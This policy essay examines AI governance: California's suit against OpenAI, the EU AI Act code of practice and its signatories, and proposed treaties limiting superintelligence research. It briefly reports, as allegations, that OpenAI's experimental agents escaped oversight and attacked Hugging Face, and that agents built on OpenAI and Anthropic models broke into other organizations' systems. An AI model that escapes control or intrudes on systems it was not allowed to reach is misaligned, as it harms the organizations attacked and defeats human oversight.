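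States have similar laws, and California has now used its own against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified.

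No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If California wins its deception claim, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them and word them vaguely. The state's other claim, that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself and could succeed even against a company that had made no promises.

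Legislatures can also turn pledges into law, as California did with part of the Seoul commitments when it passed SB 53 in 2025. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and make no materially false statements about doing so, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company still writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. California can therefore penalize a developer that secretly ignores a promise to pause, but not one that openly withdraws the promise, as Anthropic did. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has a code of practice that developers may sign.

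The 2026 accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its four steps into law. The 2023 commitments give some reason for doubt. The Biden administration followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked when he returned to office. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that officials had known in 2023 that pledges alone would not be enough.

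Audits could strengthen a pledge without a new law, because a company has more reason to comply if it knows someone will check. An audit can still be useful if the company pays for it. American companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for that work, a public board inspects the auditors, and investors can sue them. AI evaluators have no comparable system. The accord also does not specify what a board committee must do if an evaluator finds a serious problem.

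### Objections to the 2026 accord

Critics can fairly say that the accord mostly commits companies to what they were already doing. Sanger notes that many of the executives at the signing were already taking the steps it calls for. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and two weeks before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised embedded evaluators. Sanger writes that the accord added such a commitment, with outside experts able to raise the alarm, but the published wording calls only for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which is weaker than what the two companies had already promised.

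The accord's defenders can reply that the same steps may be new for other signatories. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had not joined the September promise, and a shared text makes it somewhat more awkward for any of them to drop outside review later. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. That is a reasonable argument against doing nothing, but Congress could also pass a national law without waiting for other countries.

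The accord may also favor the companies that signed it. They agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and if Congress later adopts those standards, six of the richest developers will have written rules for their smaller competitors. If the required reviews cost $5 million, for example, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10% to the cost of a $50 million one.

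The usual reply is that the accord covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones), and that these companies can afford evaluators. Whether this protects smaller developers depends on which companies a future law covers. Microsoft and Amazon also stayed out, which suggests that signing offers no large commercial advantage, though they may not have had the chance to sign. For now the accord imposes no costs on companies outside it, so it probably benefits signatories mainly by helping them argue against a stricter law.

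## Companies that signed part or none of the European AI code

Unlike the American pledges, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers is backed by law. A company that offers its models in Europe must obey the AI Act, a regulation the EU adopted in 2024, even if it refuses to sign the code. Signing only changes how the company shows that it complies.

### What the law requires and what the code adds

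The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop AI models able to do many kinds of task and put them on the European market. Under Article 53, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

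Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training content.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that come with the most capable models and could spread widely, such as help with cyberattacks. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

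Both articles are short, and a provider could reasonably wonder what would satisfy a regulator. The code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, offers an answer. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from more than 1,400 participants. It has three chapters:

- The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Signatories generally have 14 days to answer requests for this information, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.
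- The copyright chapter asks companies to respect rights holders who opt out of having their work used for training, to prevent models from producing infringing content, and to handle complaints.
- The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, who must write a safety framework and follow it.

The code is much more detailed than the law. For example, Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not specify who in the company is responsible. Providers that sign the code commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis and a checklist for this one commitment.

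A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, it must consider commitments made under the code when setting the amount. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $6 billion.

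Signing the code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. The EU's AI Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow official European technical standards, although UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a French law firm's guide, describes signing as creating that presumption. Until those standards exist, the code is an accepted way to show compliance.

### Full signature, one chapter or none

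On 17 July 2025 the Commission confirmed that companies could sign some chapters of the code and leave out others (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers told they can opt out*). A company that leaves out a chapter cannot use that chapter to show compliance.

Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it already supported. Google signed every chapter but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. It objected in particular to departures from existing copyright law and to rules that might expose trade secrets.

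xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its explanation that part of the Act and code promotes safety, but that other requirements are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

Meta had announced on 18 July that it would not sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations. Kaplan was right that it contains specific measures the Act does not mention, such as the four kinds of responsibility for risk. But signing is voluntary and a signatory can withdraw at any time, so those measures bind a company much less firmly than the law does. His complaint about uncertainty is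 weaker, because a company that refuses the code has only the Act's general wording to guide it.

Meta announced its refusal the day after the Commission confirmed that companies could sign by chapter, so it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Meta had also promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, so part of that chapter would not have been new to it. This suggests that Meta objected to the code as a whole or saw little value in signing, rather than that it refused because of one chapter.

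| Company | Transparency and copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and other full signatories | Follow the code | Follow the code, for models with systemic risk |
| xAI | Show compliance another way | Follow the code |
| Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Show compliance another way | Show compliance another way, for models with systemic risk |

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The large developers were all still on the list, but some small companies were no longer on it, including Accexible, which had been listed that April. The page gives no reason for these changes.

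### The cost of not signing

A company that does not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means" of complying with the AI Act, which the European Commission assesses. It has to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code. Meta refused to sign, but it may still have to study the code closely and justify each difference.

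The Commission also warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation, because it would know less about how they were complying. That is a fair reason, but the prospect of more requests also gives companies a motive to sign. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies into the code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). "Forcing" overstates it, since the Act has no penalty for refusing to sign. A company with good lawyers and a sound safety program might prefer to defend its own methods.

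The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. But it could not fine any provider until 2 August 2026, so non-signatories such as Meta also had a year without fines. Every provider has until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

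Meta cannot avoid most of the remaining duties by releasing its models' weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, then its most capable model. If the model has systemic risk, as a model near the frontier probably does, the full documentation and safety duties apply whether or not Meta releases the weights.

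### The first information requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, the office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

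In its safety requests, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions. Signing the code does not fulfill the duty to publish that summary, because the Commission has a separate template for it, so even a full signatory could have received a copyright request.

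In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies had received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv had reported more than 30 copyright requests, but that may have been the total for both subjects, which is how Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) uses the figure.

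If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines under these rules.

So far there is no public evidence that the Commission has treated refusers more harshly than signatories. The only Western recipients of its requests that Virkkunen has named are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. Signing did not exempt them from questions, but agents built on their models had broken into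 other organizations' systems, and a regulator would have asked about that whether or not they had signed.

The Commission has not disclosed whether Meta or xAI received requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received any because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Signatories may find such contact easier, since they belong to a task force that the AI Office chairs. But Virkkunen did not name the providers, and Meta could have talked to the office without signing. A fair comparison would require the names of all recipients and what each was asked, and would have to separate companies with recent incidents from those without.

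In an open letter summarized by Uuk, several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, the Commission may be unable to tell whether signatories do what they say.

### Chinese developers

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The safety commitments they signed in China have no standing under EU law. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so not signing the code leaves them with the same legal duties as Meta. Rhein-Zeitung reports that the Commission has sent several Chinese companies binding requests for information.

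Many Chinese models are open-source, so their providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models have systemic risk. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. V3 was still close to the best models of its time. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, but it has to make the case for doing so. Newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold.

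Enforcement would be harder against a Chinese developer with no staff or income in Europe. The Commission could order it to withdraw a model, but Europeans who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has more to lose than a company that only publishes models online.

### Whether separate chapters won a signature

Two weeks after the Commission allowed companies to sign only part of the code, xAI signed the part it approved of. This is the simplest argument for dividing the code. xAI's objection to the rest seems sincere, since companies don't usually go to court just to support an excuse, and in December 2025 xAI sued California over a state law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

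Like xAI, Google disliked the copyright rules and could have left that chapter out, but it signed the whole code. xAI might have done the same if its only alternative had been to refuse entirely, as Meta did. However, Google has a much larger business in Europe and more reason to want good relations with the Commission, so its decision is weak evidence of what xAI would have done.

Whether dividing the code was worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that xAI would have signed an undivided one. Let *S* be the value of its signature on the safety chapter and *R* the value of its signature on the other two. Dividing the code gains *S* if xAI would otherwise have refused, and loses *R* if it would otherwise have signed everything. The expected gain is (1 − *p*)*S* − *pR*, which is positive when *p* is less than *S*/(*S* + *R*). That threshold is one-third if all three chapters are equally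 valuable, and one-half if the safety chapter is worth as much as the other two together.

Letting companies sign the code's chapters separately probably did more good than harm, because it seems to have done little to weaken other companies' commitments. They could have left out the copyright chapter too, but xAI is the only partial signatory on the Commission's list. The gain from xAI signing one chapter was also modest, since xAI had already promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and Article 55 would have applied to its most capable models anyway.

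For the same reason, xAI still has duties on the subjects it disliked. It needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, whereas India's unlisted reactors are closed to inspectors. xAI avoided only the code's version of those duties. That could matter a good deal, but only if the Commission accepts much weaker measures from xAI than it expects from signatories.

Two kinds of document would help settle the question. xAI's correspondence with the Commission in July 2025 might show whether it had threatened to refuse the whole code, or had been prepared to sign all of it until the option to sign only part appeared. The measures xAI has since reported on transparency and copyright, compared with the two chapters it rejected, would show what it avoided in practice. The next revision of the code will also provide evidence about other companies, because the AI Office must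 review the text at least every two years and will ask signatories to sign any new version. If several of them then drop the copyright chapter, the Commission will have begun to lose signatures it already had because of the option that brought in xAI.

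## Proposed treaties on advanced AI and the states that stay out

Meta refused to sign the European code but still has to obey the AI Act, whereas no such law binds a state that refuses a treaty. If the treaty is meant to prevent a disaster that a single developer could cause, one refusal may be enough to make it fail. The most detailed proposal for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

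*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), puts similar rules into a more conventional treaty with a 15-member council.

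Both drafts would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about three times as many operations as the ban would allow, so the ban would cover models that need less computation to train than some already in public use.

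### What non-parties would lose

Article I would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. Even sales of ordinary advanced chips, such as those in phones, would need authorization.

These controls could have a large effect because few companies make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. MIRI argues in a post about non-parties that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. Chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear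 out or become obsolete.

A state that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision. MIRI also proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses and helping poorer countries with the costs. It suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties, whose companies might otherwise undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. The treaty draft mentions trade restrictions as a response to dangerous work or a violation, but it contains no general ban on services from non-parties.

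Article VIII forbids parties to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The restricted subjects include better training methods, training on consumer hardware and more efficient AI chips. MIRI wants these duties to keep applying to people who go abroad, so a researcher who moved to a state outside the treaty to continue banned work would risk arrest.

Article XII covers the use of force. Outside emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage a project through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy hardware by military action. It must act proportionately, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat has ended. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime.

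### No settled status in between

The drafts divide states only into parties and non-parties, but they do not treat every non-party as a threat. Article XII applies to any state, party or not, if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. A non-party with no advanced AI program would lose access to chips, but no one would have grounds to attack it.

Article II of the draft treaty presumes that unauthorized AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. The treaty body can exempt safe projects, but the draft sets out no way for a non-party to apply. If a non-party exceeded the limit by training a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, other governments could treat the model as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though its makers had a harmless purpose and their government had never accepted the limit.

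The commentary suggests two milder arrangements that do not appear in the articles. Scher and colleagues note that people in non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, though the coalition could end this access too. They also hope that Taiwan will follow the rules without signing. India earned access to reactor fuel by opening some of its reactors to inspectors, but the proposal defines no similar way to earn access to chips for a state that would open its data centers but not restrict its research. The coalition could make an exception, but such a state could not count on one.

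The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a better rule for states that stay out. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-parties, but Article 4 lets members exempt a non-party that fully complies with the controls and supplies data to prove it. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give an outsider a reason to accept limits and report on its chips, and members could withdraw the exemption if the outsider stopped.

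### The chemical trade precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a test of whether denying goods to non-members makes them join. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Members may trade those on Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents, only with each other. Since April 2000 the same has applied to Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene. Members may sell these to a non-member if its government certifies that nobody will use them for weapons or resell them.

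The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 parties when it took effect and now has 193. In the United States, trade was one of the arguments for joining. Chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention days before it took effect. But the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so it had other reasons to join.

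The trade limits did not bring every state into the convention. Israel, which has a substantial chemical industry, has never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it. Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

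AI chips would give a coalition more leverage than chemicals did, because the chips have fewer suppliers and no good substitute. But most states would also have to give up more to join. They had no chemical weapons to begin with, whereas every member of the AI coalition would give up the chance to develop more capable general AI.

Trade limits based on treaty membership can penalize governments that are willing to comply but unable to join. Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention because the United Nations treats it as part of China, and China's membership does not bring inspectors to the island. Taiwan has said it will follow the rules, but its companies still cannot buy Schedule 2 chemicals from member states, under a restriction meant to put pressure on states that refuse to join.

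If an AI treaty cut off chip trade with non-members, including Taiwan, its members would lose their main source of chips. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, before it lost China's seat at the United Nations. It still considers itself bound by the treaty and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues describe this as adherence without signing, but Taiwan was continuing duties it had already accepted.

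The nuclear arrangement also depended on American power. Taiwan secretly worked toward nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and the United States forced it to stop twice, the second time after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA defected with evidence. An AI version would also need China's tolerance, because China would have a veto in the coalition's council.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

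Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze a different bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. They model two states racing to develop a form of AI that would give the winner a large advantage. In the bargain, the trailing state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology.

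The leader could offer money instead, but the other state would have little reason to trust the offer. Suppose the other state is two years behind and accepts annual payments to stop its research. After three years it is five years behind and can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader can stop paying. The other state can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. If the leader makes one large payment instead, the other state can take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the other state close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

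When the prize for winning is large, the bargain can require that the gap between the leader and the other state be neither too small nor too large. A state that is very close may prefer to try to win, while one that is far behind poses too little threat to make the leader share. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can work without perfect monitoring. They point out that a leader who hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, which reduces the benefit of cheating.

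By this reasoning, supervised computing is a weaker incentive than it looks. If an outsider gives up its own chips and rents the coalition's, it can no longer resume the race by itself, and the coalition could later cut it off. MIRI's researchers would see that as an advantage, since they want no one to be able to race. Their draft also rules out sharing the most useful discoveries, because it bans spreading better training methods. The sharing bargain better suits a leader that intends to continue developing AI, and it does not protect anyone if the leader's own AI is the danger.

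Shared technology could also help the recipient build what it promised not to, as Canada's reactor helped India build its first nuclear device. AI discoveries may be even harder than nuclear technology to separate into safe and dangerous kinds, since a better training method can improve both safe and dangerous systems.

### Four months' notice

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that some capable states will stay out of an agreement and asks how quickly signatories should be able to leave it. In his scenario, China and the members of NATO accept a limit on training, while weaker non-signatories keep some ability to develop advanced AI. He also assumes that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an increase in a non-signatory's computing power.

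Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead if an outsider that had been far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building a data center for them. He takes the limit to be roughly what one American data center contributes to a leading training run. He chooses four months because a company has completed one frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes 12 months. This notice period would be shorter than about 70% of those in 86 international agreements. If no such outsider existed, he would include no right to withdraw.

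The calculation assumes that members notice the construction immediately. If the outsider takes *b* months to build, a member notices after *d* months and the notice period is *n* months, the member becomes free *d* + *n* − *b* months after the building is finished. With four months for both construction and notice, a two-month delay in noticing leaves the member two months late. If construction takes 12 months, the member is free six months before it ends. A short notice period also has a drawback, because members would have only four months to respond when one of them left to race.

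MIRI's draft treaty requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. Even if a member noticed the fastest builder at once, it would be free of the treaty eight months too late. But the draft relies on stopping outsiders, so members don't need to be able to catch up. Before leaving, a state must give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Finke's figures also depend on a high limit. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's researchers would allow, would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100 chips. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. An outsider could put them in an existing building, so the time needed to build a large data center would give members no useful warning. Finke acknowledges that building times could shrink if the treaty restricted smaller centers.

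### Objections to controlling outsiders

A state that has not joined the treaty would break no promise by exceeding the treaty's training limit. The drafters justify stopping such a state as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act against even an imminent attack, and training a model is much further from an attack than that. Under the draft, parties agree not to treat properly limited strikes as aggression, but a non-party under attack has not agreed to this and may have nuclear weapons.

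This objection is much weaker against refusing to sell chips, which governments already do without the buyer's consent. MIRI cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as historical examples of how to handle outsiders. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, so the example is discouraging for a treaty that must not fail even once.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, object that China would cheat on a treaty while American courts made American companies comply. They also think a slowdown would help China because China is behind. MIRI's researchers share the distrust, so they would let the United States and China each verify the other's compliance, with inspectors from both countries present before any large training run.

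Dodge and Hochberg also argue that verification is almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or plan a cyberattack without any visible change. They say the AI model Claude wrote most of the part of the article that contains this argument. It is a good argument against inspecting how people use a model, but the draft mainly limits training and the number of chips, which are easier to observe. The article itself names chipmaking tools and advanced packaging as points where one state can slow another.

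Progress in algorithms is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about four years a training run of 10²² operations would match one of 10²⁴ today, and 16 H100s could complete it in a week. MIRI replies that a state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. If isolation slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, for example, the same hundredfold reduction would take about 11 years. But progress can also come suddenly, as it did with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which on its own cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

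The treaty body could respond by lowering its limits immediately, though the change would need approval after 30 days. Lower limits would restrain members, but for a state outside the treaty they would only reduce the level at which others might use force against it.

### Checking that something is absent

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the episode to show that how much doubt to accept is a political decision for governments. He warns that AI monitoring could fall into a cycle in which a state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads its rivals to demand more access. Better AI analysis can detect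 more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data.

Daley still thinks it is sensible to monitor large training runs for now, because they need chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He cautions that some models gain new abilities from extra computing after training, which a limit on training would not cover.

Nuclear history gives some support for starting with incomplete checks. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, each of which followed a weaker one. States accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A state outside the treaty would therefore help inspectors develop methods for a later treaty if it opened a few data centers to them.

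| Outsider's promise | How others could check it now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rent monitored chips abroad for all large projects | Records and inspectors at the data centers in member states | Hidden chips at home |
| Declare all very large data centers | Satellites, power use, chip sales and intelligence | Chips spread across small sites |
| Keep the chips at a named site switched off | Inspectors, seals and cameras | Activity elsewhere |
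| Run existing models at a named site but train no large ones | Inspectors who check power, cables and records | Possible exposure of secrets |
| Build no small clusters and do no banned research | Informants, interviews and published papers | No reliable way to confirm it |

The first promise is the easiest to check because the coalition would control the hardware. The second can be checked without the outsider's cooperation. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with around 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can exceed the proposed training limit in less than two weeks. Outsiders can therefore credibly promise not to build at the largest scale, but they cannot yet prove that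 they are staying within the treaty's rules.

Promises about what chips do at a named site need more intrusive checks. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could restrict training by allowing only slow cables. Chips that securely report their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off.

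An outsider could also promise to announce large data centers before it starts building them. Satellites could later show whether it had kept this promise, and it would not have to reveal anything about its models. If it gave six months' warning, members could adopt a ten-month notice period with the same protection that Finke gets from a four-month one, and they would have more time to respond if a member decided to leave.
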